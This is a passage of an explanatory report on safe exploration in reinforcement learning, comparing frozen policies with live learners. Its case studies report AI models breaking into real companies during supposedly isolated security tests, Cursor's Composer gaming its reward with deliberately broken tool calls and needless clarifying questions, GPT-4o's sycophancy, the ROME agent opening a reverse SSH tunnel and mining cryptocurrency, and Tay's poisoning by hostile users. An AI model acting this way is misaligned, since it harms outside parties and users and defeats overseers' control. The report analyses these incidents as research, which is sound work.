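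The theorem does not cover agents that never aim for asymptotic optimality. One of these is AIXI, Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent, which assigns a prior probability to every computable environment and maximises expected reward. Cohen and colleagues show how a simplified version can stop exploring. A safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second action gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the agent starts out believing there is a 50 per cent chance that it will always give 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action at the start and returning to the safe one if it fails is worth 0.5875, so the agent explores. If it tries at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes 99 per cent sure that the action will always give 0. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, less than the safe action's 0.5, so the agent never tries it again.

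People live with unanswered questions in the same way. As a child, one of the paper's authors wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He did not jump, though it bothered him that he could never find out.

The theorem also does not specify when the catastrophe would happen, so an asymptotically optimal agent that runs for a month may well survive. It does not directly describe today's neural networks, which are not guaranteed to be optimal in every computable environment, but they can still cause catastrophes through random errors and bad generalisation. The theorem mainly shows that asymptotic optimality, a popular ideal of perfect learning, is the wrong goal where something irreplaceable is at stake.

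### Is safe exploration a separate problem?

If a catastrophe is just a very bad outcome, safe exploration might not need to be a separate research field. Engineers could treat the whole deployment as one long decision problem, assign enormous losses to catastrophes, and look for a learner with low regret. One catastrophe would dominate the learner's regret, so a low-regret learner would have to avoid catastrophes while still gathering useful information.

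That is a reasonable way to state the goal, and Plaut and colleagues do something similar. They compare the agent's total reward with its mentor's when both start from the same state, so an agent that falls into a trap the mentor would have avoided does badly. But even with the goal stated this way, the mirrored environments show that no learner can guarantee low regret from trial and error alone once such losses are possible.

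If each disaster carries a fixed penalty, even one of a million points, a learner can cause an endless series of them and still have sublinear regret, as in the example above. To rule that out, the penalty would have to grow with the length of the run, or the target would have to be total risk instead of regret.

A different argument is that safe exploration is ordinary competence, because an agent that makes no mistakes by its own standards is simply a capable agent. This fits exploration that helps with the current task, such as reading a log before restarting a server, which a more capable policy will do well without any special method. It fits less well when the training code adds random actions to collect data for later episodes. Those actions sacrifice performance in the current episode, and a more capable policy would not remove them. In live deployment, today's customers bear the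 harm from these actions, while later customers get most of the benefit. This conflict is a good reason to treat safe exploration as a separate problem, and to count the harm during learning as well as the quality of the final policy.

### How far prior knowledge helps

Real agents usually start with more knowledge than the learner in the mirrored environments. A language model has been trained on many warnings about deleting backups, and its developers can add more. Kosoy accepts that prior knowledge is not a strong assumption, because people already have the knowledge needed for any task they can do. But getting that knowledge into the algorithm is hard, because much of it is intuitive and difficult to write down.

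An agent that is 99.9 per cent sure it is in environment 1 will take action a. If that confidence is justified, this is far better than tossing a coin, because the agent will fall into the trap only about once in a thousand such choices, though the risk still adds up over many choices or many copies of the agent. The agent may do worse than the coin if its confidence is misplaced.

A bad prior can also make an agent far too cautious. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove this for AIXI, an agent with unlimited computing power. For any computable policy, however poor, they construct a "dogmatic prior" that puts most of its weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives no reward forever after the agent first deviates from it. While the agent follows the policy, it sees no evidence against this belief,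 so the belief persists.

In one version, the agent gives 99 per cent probability to the punishing environment. Leaving the policy is then worth at most about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the agent will never leave a policy that earns 0.02. In the doctoral thesis's example, AIXI has to predict a sequence of ones and zeros. A dogmatic prior can keep it on a policy that gets only every third digit right, although random guessing would get half right.

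An agent that overestimates the danger of an action avoids it, so it never gathers the evidence that would correct the estimate. If it underestimates the danger, it gathers that evidence only by causing the catastrophe. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats the standard remedy of adding exploration, such as Thompson sampling, but in a world with real traps that exploration can destroy the agent.

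Partial knowledge and the option to do nothing do not always protect a learner from catastrophe. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study an agent that sees an input at each step and either applies an existing policy or abstains for a reward of 0. The policy can earn at most 1 point, but its losses have no limit. The policy works on the most familiar input, and similar inputs give similar rewards. Even with these advantages, an algorithm that always acts on its first input can have infinite expected regret if very unfamiliar inputs are common enough.

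Caution alone cannot prevent large regret when every input is unfamiliar. Suppose a run has 1,000 steps, and acting either earns 1 point at every step or loses 999 at every step. The inputs are all too far from the familiar one for the agent to know in advance which is true. If both possibilities are equally likely, an agent that acts even once has an expected regret of at least 499.5. An agent that always abstains has an expected regret of 500, because half the time it gives up 1,000 points. The mirrored environments pose the same problem, except that here the agent has a safe action.

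Liaw and Plaut also show that if the inputs come from a fixed distribution, an algorithm that acts only in a trusted region around familiar inputs, and stops where the evidence suggests harm, achieves sublinear regret. The bound worsens exponentially with the number of input dimensions, so it is of little use for images or text.

### Possible ways out

Plaut and colleagues sort the assumptions behind theoretical guarantees into recoverable errors, prior knowledge and external help. Each would get the agent through the mirrored environments, and each can fail in practice:

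| Assumption | Effect in the mirrored environments | What the server agent would need | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior knowledge | The agent knows which action is safe | A correct list of files it must never delete | The list is incomplete or out of date |
| Recoverability | A wrong choice costs only limited time | Working backups of everything it can change | A backup is faulty, or the harm is a data leak that no backup can undo |
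| Outside help | The agent asks before it chooses | An engineer who knows the answer and replies in time | The agent does not ask, or the engineer is wrong |

Recoverability needs a careful definition, because a mistake that can eventually be repaired can still ruin all of the future that the agent takes into account. Leike and colleagues compare an agent that follows the worst possible policy until time t and then switches to the best one with an agent that follows the best policy throughout. The environment is recoverable if the difference in the reward they can expect from time t onward shrinks to zero as t grows. Under some conditions on discounting, an agent that is asymptotically optimal in such an environment has sublinear regret.

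Common discounting makes this condition hard to meet. With a discount factor of 0.99 per minute, about 99 per cent of the weight falls on the next 7.6 hours. A full-day outage therefore eliminates nearly all the discounted future reward, measured from when the outage starts, whether it comes in the first week or the tenth year. An environment where such outages remain possible is not recoverable in this sense, even if engineers can repair every outage.

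A learner can avoid catastrophe in the mirrored environments by asking a single question, as long as someone else knows the answer. Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the Mentee agent of Cohen and colleagues, and the algorithm of Plaut and colleagues all rely on such outside help. Agents that plan for the worst plausible case rely more on prior knowledge, and their caution means they give up asymptotic optimality.

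A learner cannot safely test these assumptions by trial. If it deletes the only copy of some data to see whether the deletion can be reversed, and it can't, the test has caused the catastrophe. Engineers have to check the assumptions another way, for example by restoring the backups on a spare machine before they let the agent delete anything.

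## How this differs from deploying a policy trained beforehand

One way to give engineers time for such checks is to finish all the learning before release. The server agent could practise in a copy of the data centre, where deleted files cost nothing. Developers could then test the finished policy, freeze its parameters and put it in charge of the real machines. The two arrangements differ on five points:

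| | Frozen policy | Live learner |
|---|---|---|
| Where exploration happens | In a simulator, in supervised trials, or in the past decisions of people whose records it learns from | In the live system |
| Who bears the cost | Mostly the developer | Users, bystanders and the system's owner |
| Whether the tested version is the one that runs | Yes, though it may meet situations that the tests left out | Only until the next update |
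| What an error does to later behaviour | Nothing: the policy repeats it until staff replace the policy | The next update may correct the error or make it more common |
| What happens when the world changes | Performance declines until staff retrain the policy | The policy adapts, if the reward reflects the change |

Before release, developers can also reverse bad learning without repairing anything in the outside world. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a case from February 2026 in which a Claude model in training was gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Staff returned to an earlier checkpoint and discarded three days of training. The developer of a live server agent can restore a checkpoint just as easily, but that won't bring back any files the discarded version deleted.

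Learning only from old records also has a weakness, because a policy's small errors can compound. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with a policy that imitates an expert and errs with probability ε in the situations the expert met. One mistake can take it into a situation the expert never met, where it may keep making mistakes until the end of the task. Over H steps, the best available bound on expected mistakes grows as H²ε. If the policy instead trains on situations it reached itself, with the expert supplying the right answers, the bound grows as Hε. With ε = 0.001 and 100 steps, the bounds are 10 mistakes and 0.1, ignoring a constant. This is a reason to train on data from the policy's own behavior (on-policy data), but developers can collect it in a simulator or with an engineer at the controls.

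### Learning from records alone

Offline reinforcement learning removes new exploration from training. The server agent would learn from two years of engineers' decisions without operating a machine until release. But it must estimate the value of actions that no engineer took, then choose the action with the highest estimate. Suppose ten operations are all truly worth 5 points, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 6.5. An offline learner can't correct this mistake during training, whereas a live learner would discover it by trying the operation, as Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) point out in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*.

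The usual remedy is pessimism, which lowers the estimates for actions that have little support in the data. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the rule for one such method, pessimistic value iteration:

Q(s, a) = estimated reward + estimated value of what follows − Γ(s, a)

The penalty Γ grows with the uncertainty about action a in state s. Suppose it equals 10/√n for an action with n records. Restarting a service has 10,000 records and an average of 5 points, so its pessimistic value is 4.9. Shifting traffic has four records and an average of 8, so its pessimistic value is 3, and the agent restarts the service. An optimistic live learner would add Γ instead of subtracting it. It would value shifting traffic at 13 and try it at once, and it would just as readily try deleting an archive, even if there were no records of anyone doing so.

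Kumar and colleagues get a similar effect without measuring uncertainty directly. Their training objective pushes down the estimates for actions the new policy favours and pushes up those for actions common in the records. In a simple table of values, each update lowers an action's target by

α (π/π_β − 1)

where π is the action's probability under the new policy, π_β is its share of the records in that state, and α sets the strength. If the policy would shift traffic in 90 per cent of overloads but engineers did so in 10 per cent, shifting loses 8 points with α = 1. As an action's share of the records approaches zero, the penalty grows without limit. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough α, the policy's estimated value is very probably no higher than its true value. For simplicity, the main proof assumes that every action has some records in each state covered. In experiments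 the method often earned two to five times as much as earlier ones.

Pessimism limits what the agent can learn. If shifting traffic is actually worth 8 points, the server agent loses 3 points at every overload and never learns this. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) proves that, in a class of problems with linear structure, a pessimistic learner does about as well as any method could with the same data. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* measures the limit with a coefficient that compares the situations in the records with those the best policy would meet. When the best policy depends on something entirely absent from the records, the coefficient is infinite, and improvement is impossible without further assumptions. As a rule of thumb, the paper recommends avoiding policy improvement and staying closer to the recorded behaviour when the coefficient is above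 about 100. Pessimism can also be more cautious than the data require. *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) reduces this problem by cautiously estimating the whole policy's value from its starting state, instead of penalising every action separately.

Pessimism doesn't guarantee safety after release either. Suppose the engineers always checked the backup schedule before deleting files, but the schedule isn't in the records. The records contain thousands of harmless deletions, so the penalty is tiny, and the released policy deletes files while a backup is running. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* describes the same problem in medicine, where a doctor's choice of treatment may depend on something missing from the patient's chart.

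The penalty also depends on the largest loss the designer thinks possible. In the bounds of Kumar and colleagues, uncertainty grows in proportion to that loss and shrinks with the square root of the number of records. If an action could lose a million points, 1,000 harmless records still leave an uncertainty of about 30,000 points, ignoring constants, which is far larger than the ordinary differences between actions. If the designer assumes that no action can lose more than 10 points, the uncertainty is about 0.3 points, and the rare disaster does not affect the policy.

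### Making the mistakes in a simulation

Offline learning can use only past trials. *Online Learning 2*, a post about an idea from the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor, describes a setup in which the learner can run new trials, including catastrophic ones, in a phase where they do no harm. The trials can run in a simulator, or human overseers can evaluate a proposed action without anyone carrying it out. The learner then selects one policy for deployment, which must almost always avoid catastrophe.

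The model is a bandit problem in which each arm is a complete policy. For each input, a policy earns a reward R and carries a catastrophic risk C, and its payoff is R − C/τ, where τ is a very small risk tolerance. If τ is one in a million, a catastrophe that is certain to happen reduces the payoff by a million points.

Testing on ordinary inputs would take far too long, because the dangerous ones are rare. The learner therefore also draws inputs from a guess about where each policy is likely to fail. The guess needs only a "grain of truth", meaning that the probability it gives each dangerous input must be at least 1/a times that input's share of the policy's actual catastrophes, for some known number a. Suppose a policy deletes the last backup on one input in a million, and a is 100. Finding the failure would take a million ordinary inputs on average, but at most 100 drawn from the guess.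 The learner then weights the results by how often each input occurs in deployment, so a danger that will practically never arise doesn't rule out a useful policy. The number of trials needed depends on a instead of 1/τ.

Training a policy beforehand prevents catastrophes only if the learner knows how often each input will occur after release, at least one available policy carries no catastrophic risk, and the simulator shows the same disasters that the real system would suffer. The post concedes that these conditions are hard to meet. If training relies on a guess about deployment that leaves out a kind of disaster, no amount of testing against that guess will reveal the danger. In the mirrored environments, practice in a simulator helps only if whoever built it already knew which action leads to the trap.

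Finally, the learner's actions in the first phase must not affect the outside world. The post warns that allowing catastrophic trials is no longer acceptable if an AI system can escape its simulation.

### Frozen models in real systems

In 2026, Claude models reached real systems during tests that their developer, Anthropic, had meant to isolate. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. These were evaluation runs, which measure a model without training it, so the models' actions did not change their parameters.

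Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three cases the company found. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it within an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's systems. Anthropic later found a fourth case, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

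In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It revised that view in September after replaying parts of the runs with altered evidence, and attributed the behaviour to both recklessness and biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw each piece of output from the incident on its own, they judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgement in its written reasoning for about 1 per cent of its actions. In replays that began just before the model committed to its plan to upload the package, stronger evidence raised the share that mentioned a possibly real target from about 11 to 88 per cent, but barely changed the rate of harmful action. An unambiguous statement that the host was live on the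 public internet stopped the original plan, but in 22 per cent of those replays the model looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

Anthropic did not find a single root cause. It suspects that its many simulated training environments may bias models towards assuming they are in a simulation whenever they are uncertain. That would be a serious problem for Taylor's approach, because a policy that practises catastrophes harmlessly could learn to treat real ones as practice. Flawed training tasks may also have contributed. Anthropic deliberately trained a variant of Opus 4.8 on tasks that rewarded cheating, then tested it in a simplified simulation of an attack that OpenAI's models had carried out on the AI platform Hugging Face. The variant attacked in 38 per cent of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did.

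Live learning might not have corrected the behaviour. If the training code had rewarded each captured flag, capturing one by breaking into a real company would have made similar break-ins more likely. Freezing the policy prevents that feedback but does not limit the harm the policy can do in a single run, and these runs each lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

### Adapting with fixed parameters

Mythos 5 took more than 1,800 actions in its run. It tried one email provider after another, looked for a phone number, searched for money to pay for one, and eventually went back to a free email service that worked. The model was exploring, even though its parameters didn't change. The results accumulated in its context, the text it reads before choosing each action, and affected what it tried next.

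Freezing the parameters fixes how a model responds to each possible history, but the history keeps growing, so the same model can act differently when it meets the same situation again. Behdin and colleagues accept that this can count as a form of continual learning, but consider it an open question whether a model can explore and work out which actions caused which results using a context of limited length. The agents in *Learn2Play Bench* already improve at unfamiliar games in this way. But they can't avoid the problem of the mirrored environments, because the rule "toss a coin, then repeat whatever was rewarded" is itself a fixed response to history and still falls into the trap half the time.

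Adaptation through context also makes it less certain that a model will behave in deployment as it did in testing, even if its parameters have not changed. Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 incident with a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90 per cent of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40 per cent when three of its own turns came in between. Without a reminder it never stopped. A test that checked obedience only right after the instruction would have missed most of this problem. Anthropic now plans to include runs of thousands of turns in its alignment tests.

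Stored memory carries such changes from one session to the next. Suppose the server agent writes itself a note that clearing the archive frees space and causes no complaints. If the first complaint takes a day to arrive, every agent that reads the note in the meantime may repeat the mistake. An engineer can delete a bad note more easily than a habit spread across a network's parameters, but only after identifying it. For these purposes, an agent with memory is a live learner, so developers need to test it after its memory has filled up.

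### The case for learning after release

Behdin and colleagues argue that many deployed systems should never stop learning. They limit the claim to cases where a trustworthy reward signal remains available after release, and where the world is too complex for the agent to find or represent the best policy. A program that plays checkers perfectly has nothing more to learn, because the game has been solved. For other systems, they identify four sources of change:

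- The agent changes its own environment. A recommendation system alters its users' tastes, and sending a driver to one passenger changes which drivers are free for the next.
- The environment changes for other reasons, such as seasons, worn parts or new regulations.
- The owners' goals change, so the reward function has to change with them.
- The agent meets situations that no finite training period could cover. These include "black swans", rare and very harmful events that an agent may treat as impossible.

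On this view, training a policy and then freezing it only postpones the problem. The frozen policy declines until staff notice and retrain it, and then the new version starts to decline too. Behdin and colleagues show this decline in Rusting Pendulum, a simulation in which an agent must swing a hinged rod upright while rust stiffens the joint. They saved copies of a continual learner every 30,000 steps and ran them without further updates. In a version without rust, the later copies did as well as the learner. With rust, the copies fell behind because they had never learned to push hard enough, while the learner stayed close to the best possible performance.

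The experiment supports the claim about decline but provides little evidence about safety. A fallen pendulum can always swing up again, so exploration can't cause an irreparable loss. The frozen copies were also never retrained, whereas most companies would replace them from time to time.

Behdin and colleagues acknowledge the safety argument for a fixed policy, which is that developers can test it exhaustively and catalogue its failures before release. They reply that in a changing world such a policy will either degrade unsafely or need human intervention, and that both carry risks. They cite methods for safer learning, including training agents to act cautiously in unfamiliar situations, and suggest that a live learner could adapt to new safety rules without being retrained from scratch. They also recommend constant monitoring and a fallback policy, to make a system that adapts safer than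 one that stays fixed.

These arguments show that a policy should change after release, but developers can change it without letting it experiment on users. They can retrain it on new records or in an updated simulator and test the result before release. Behdin and colleagues accept periodic retraining as a legitimate form of learning, but object that people, instead of the agent, usually decide when and how to update. That human decision is valuable where a mistake could be irreparable, because it gives someone a chance to notice that the new policy deletes backups.

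A penalty comes too late to prevent the first disaster, so live learning is a poor way to handle rare, unforeseen disasters, and penalties alone are a poor way to teach a learner new safety rules. Behdin and colleagues note that irreversible failures in real systems can make average reward a misleading measure of performance.

Which arrangement is safer depends on how fast the frozen policy becomes dangerous and how much risk the live learner adds. Suppose a frozen policy has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe on its first day, and that chance rises by one in 100,000 each day until retraining resets it. A live learner stays up to date, but its exploration carries a constant risk of one in 10,000 a day. Over 30 days, the live learner's risk is about 0.3 per cent. The frozen policy's risk is about 0.47 per cent with monthly retraining, but only 0.12 per cent with weekly retraining.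 For code suggestions or ride matching, where most errors do little harm, these risks may matter less than the gains from constant adaptation. The developer of a server agent with permission to delete backups would need estimates of both risks before choosing, and Rusting Pendulum provides neither.

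## What has happened in systems that learn while acting

Records from systems that learn in live use could supply such estimates, but few such systems exist. As examples of the usual train-then-fix practice, Behdin and colleagues list the backgammon program TD-Gammon, the Go program AlphaGo, and controllers for stratospheric balloons and experimental fusion reactors. Their two successful exceptions are Lyft's system for matching drivers with riders and Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers. The table adds four more cases, of which only Cursor's coding agent, Composer, is clearly a live learner:

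| System | Did it learn from live use? | Time between updates | Reported problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyft driver matching | Yes | Seconds | Poor matches in an early version |
| Cursor Tab | Yes | 1.5 to 2 hours | None in Cursor's account |
| Cursor Composer | Yes | About five hours | Two learned ways to avoid bad scores |
| GPT-4o | From users' ratings, in batches | Two to three months on average | Flattery and harmful agreement |
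| ROME | No, but it trained on real servers | Not applicable | Network probing and cryptocurrency mining |
| Tay | Disputed | Unclear | Racist and other offensive posts |

### Driver matching at Lyft

Lyft's software decides every few seconds which drivers to send to which riders. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) describes how Lyft made this system learn in real time. Earlier ride-hailing systems trained on historical records and then ran unchanged for a week or so. Lyft wanted its system to adapt faster because the COVID-19 pandemic had upset the usual patterns of supply and demand.

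The learner estimates V(s), the money that a driver at a given place and time can expect to earn in the hours ahead. Ignoring cancellations, it scores a possible trip as

fare + γᵈ V(destination) − V(current position)

where d is the length of the trip. Suppose the driver's current position is worth $20. A $15 trip to a district worth $30 after discounting scores $25, while a $15 trip to a district worth $10 scores only $5. Lyft chooses the set of matches with the highest total score and then uses the results to correct its estimates. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first trip would raise the value of the driver's starting position by a tenth of $25, to $22.50. If the estimate for a district is too high, drivers who go there wait without a fare, and every four seconds of waiting lowers the estimate.

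This system does little deliberate exploration. In the published algorithm, Lyft always picks the best matches according to its current estimates, without random matches or bonuses for untried ones. Much of the variety in the data comes from the riders, whose requests take drivers all over the city. Lyft used a weighted sum of simple factors, such as the time of day, vehicle type and the driver's square on a map. It avoided deep neural networks because it considered them too opaque for real-time use in such a critical system.

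Mistakes in the estimates also tend to be reversible. Around New Year's Eve in Miami, the estimates rose as demand grew and drivers became scarce, then returned to the previous week's pattern within days. An early version of the system did not account for some complications of the marketplace and recommended a significant number of poor matches. With a poor match, a rider usually loses some time or a driver loses some money, and the next match can still be good.

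In 2021, Lyft spent a month switching the learner on and off across its cities to measure its effect. With the learner on, the share of requests for which Lyft could find no driver fell by 13 per cent. Riders cancelled 3 per cent less often, and the share of five-star ratings rose by 1 per cent. Lyft estimated the extra revenue at more than $30 million a year and extended the system to all its regions in late 2021. Behdin and colleagues write that these experiments validated the system's safety as well as its performance. However, the published results cover only availability, cancellations, ratings and revenue, not accidents or other physical harm.

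Azagirre and colleagues say similar systems are rare because "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult for many people". They add that companies mostly limit online reinforcement learning to games, simulations and relatively low-risk applications. The safety record would look worse if companies had also let learners experiment with power stations or medical treatment.

### Learning from programmers

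Cursor is a code editor with built-in AI. Smith (2026), in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*, reports that SpaceX has renamed it Grok Build, but the results here predate the change. Cursor's Tab model suggests the next edit while a programmer types, and the programmer presses Tab to accept it. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day and is updated every 1.5 to 2 hours, so each version answers about 25 to 33 million requests.

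In their post on Tab, Jackson and colleagues illustrate the training with a simple reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the programmer accepts with probability p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent. The real reward also takes account of the suggestion's size and of further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

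The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the benefit was mainly fewer interruptions. If programmers had previously accepted a quarter of all suggestions, they would have rejected about 28 per cent fewer with the new model.

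Tab can always avoid harm by showing nothing, and its suggestions have no effect until a person accepts them. Most of its failed trials therefore only distract the user for a moment. Composer can do more damage, because it is an agent that reads files, runs terminal commands and edits whole projects. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues reported that Cursor was training Composer on its users' interactions too. In each cycle, which takes about five hours, the company collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards and adjusts the model. It then runs a set of tests and releases the new version if performance has not dropped significantly.

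Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with A/B tests. The agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28 per cent more often, users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response times fell by 10.3 per cent.

Most of the agent's riskier trials happen before deployment. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of the infrastructure company Fireworks explains that a simulation can run the same task 16 or 128 times and compare the results, whereas a real user provides only one attempt. If that attempt fails, a customer has a bad experience, while a failed simulation wastes some computing time. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, adds that the model must be good before live training begins, because people would stop using a bad model and it would get no feedback.

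Despite this head start, Composer learned two ways to avoid bad scores. The first involved tool calls, the commands the agent uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because the discarded attempts could never receive a negative reward.

A simple case shows how ordinary training can produce this behaviour. Suppose the agent can either attempt a task, with a 20 per cent chance of success, or make a broken call, which is discarded from training. Success earns 1 point and failure loses 1, so an attempt earns −0.6 on average, and training makes attempts less likely. Because the two probabilities must add up to one, broken calls become more likely. This can start with only a few broken calls made by chance. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls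 as failures.

The second exploit was harder to recognise because it looked like caution. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it did not write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor wants the agent to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward gave it no reason to stop asking. The rate of editing would have fallen steeply if staff had not noticed the trend in their monitoring and changed the reward.

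Neither exploit caused an irreparable loss, as far as Cursor's account shows. They are still useful evidence about exploration, because a live learner found both without being told to look for loopholes. The second is also a warning for methods in which a learner asks a person for help, since an agent may learn to ask because asking protects its score, even when it could safely do the work.

### Harms that users do not report

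Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such exploits easier to catch. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and no user is there to object. A programmer who needs working code is harder to satisfy, so each exploit "becomes a bug report" that Cursor can use to improve the training.

This argument works well for faults that leave the user's work unfinished. After a broken tool call, for example, the programmer still has a failing program and will probably complain. But complaints are not enough to catch gradual changes, and Cursor credits its own monitoring with discovering the one involving clarifying questions. The argument also holds only if the reward truly captures what users want, a condition Jackson and colleagues state themselves.

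A security flaw would often break that condition. Suppose Composer writes a login page that works but lets an attacker read other customers' data. The programmer sees a working page and keeps the code, so Cursor's measure of how often edits persist counts the flaw as a success. If nobody discovers the flaw for 30 days, Cursor could release as many as 144 further versions, all trained with rewards for similar code. The customers whose data is exposed may never have used Cursor, so they cannot send it a dissatisfied message.

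Composer's users currently respond within about an hour of a suggested edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work for hours between inputs. Feedback will then be rarer but clearer, because users will judge a complete result instead of a single edit and may be more likely to notice that it does not work. The agent will also have more time to do damage before a user checks its work.

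Users can even reward a harmful change, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that began rolling out on 24 April 2025. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI acknowledged that this behaviour could endanger users' mental health.

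The update combined several changes, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The results of its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the positive results. The A/B test could not show whether these testers were right, because it measured users' approval, which the model was seeking too eagerly.

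The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, two days after the release was complete. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, a process that took about another day. The rollback fixed the model but could not reverse decisions users had already made on its advice.

This episode is only partly a failure of live learning, though people sometimes cite it as one. OpenAI trained the update before releasing it, and its parameters did not keep changing as people used it. The company had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, compared with several a day for Composer. The episode is mainly evidence about using customers' approval as a reward. A live learner with the same reward could have made the problem worse before anyone recognised it. With a new version every five hours, nine more could have appeared between the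 end of the rollout and that Sunday, each trained on ratings that favoured agreement.

### Real damage during training

The most alarming exploration on record came from ROME, a language-model agent for programming and other computer work that had not yet been released to customers. A team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba trained it by reinforcement learning in sandboxes, which are environments meant to isolate a program from other systems. The team's report, *Let It Flow* (2025), describes what happened when the isolation failed.

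The firewall of Alibaba's cloud service flagged security violations coming from servers used to train an agent. Some of the traffic probed Alibaba's internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The researchers first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs. They then compared the alert times with their training records and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. They also found from the logs that the agent had started these actions itself.

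In one episode, the agent opened a reverse SSH tunnel to a computer outside Alibaba. Firewalls usually block connections that start outside the network but are less strict about those that start inside. A reverse tunnel starts inside and then lets the outside computer connect back in. The agent also used some of the processors assigned to its training to mine cryptocurrency, which raised the team's costs and exposed it to legal risk. Neither the tunnel nor the mining was requested in any prompt or required by the tasks.

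ROME's training used real servers, a real network and real electricity, but ROME was not learning from customers, so its training falls somewhere between practice in a harmless copy and learning in live use. A simulated task can have real consequences, as Anthropic also found when its frozen models reached real systems during tests.

The report's account of the incident does not include how often the behaviour occurred. The team trained ROME on more than a million trajectories, each a record of a complete attempt at a task. For an agent with access to a company's servers, ten violations in a million attempts would have very different implications from a thousand.

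The cause is also uncertain. The team describes the behaviour as a side effect of tool use under reinforcement learning, but does not compare how often it occurred before and after that training. The original language model might already have been somewhat prone to producing such commands, and training could have strengthened this tendency even though mining did not help with any task. If the agent mined cryptocurrency and then solved its programming task, a basic policy-gradient update would make both more likely.

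In response, the team built training tasks with hidden temptations to act unsafely. In one type, the easiest way to finish a code edit is to alter a protected system file. The team then trained the agent on safe solutions to these tasks. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* reports that the team also tightened the restrictions on the model. The team later deployed ROME in production. The team's account of the incident doesn't give the number of violations before or after the changes, so readers can't tell how well they worked.

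### What Tay learned

Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released on Twitter and other services in March 2016, is an older and weaker precedent. Within hours it was posting racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. The company apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016).

Microsoft's own statements encouraged the view that live learning caused Tay's offensive posts. According to Fortune (2016), the company had promoted the bot with the line "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets." Its first explanation of the posts began "As it learns". But Fortune also noted that Tay was built to repeat users' statements to keep a conversation going, so it could repeat an insult on request without having learned anything from it.

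An account in the AI Incident Database, a public register of harm involving AI, supports both explanations. Users of the message board 4chan organised a campaign to flood Tay with abuse, and many exploited a function that made it repeat whatever they typed after "repeat after me". According to the account, Tay also absorbed some of the language and used it without being asked to repeat it, for example in reply to an innocent question about the comedian Ricky Gervais. That reply is weak evidence of live learning, because a bot could have produced it from text its developers collected before release. Only Microsoft's records could show whether the campaign changed Tay's later answers.

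Even if Tay did learn from the abuse, its failure had little to do with exploration, because hostile users supplied the harmful text and Tay did not discover it by trying something uncertain. The case is closer to data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of a learner's training data. Modern live learners have the same weakness in principle. A group of programmers could deliberately accept bad suggestions from Tab, although they would need a great many accounts to have much influence among 400 million requests a day.

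### Gaps in the record

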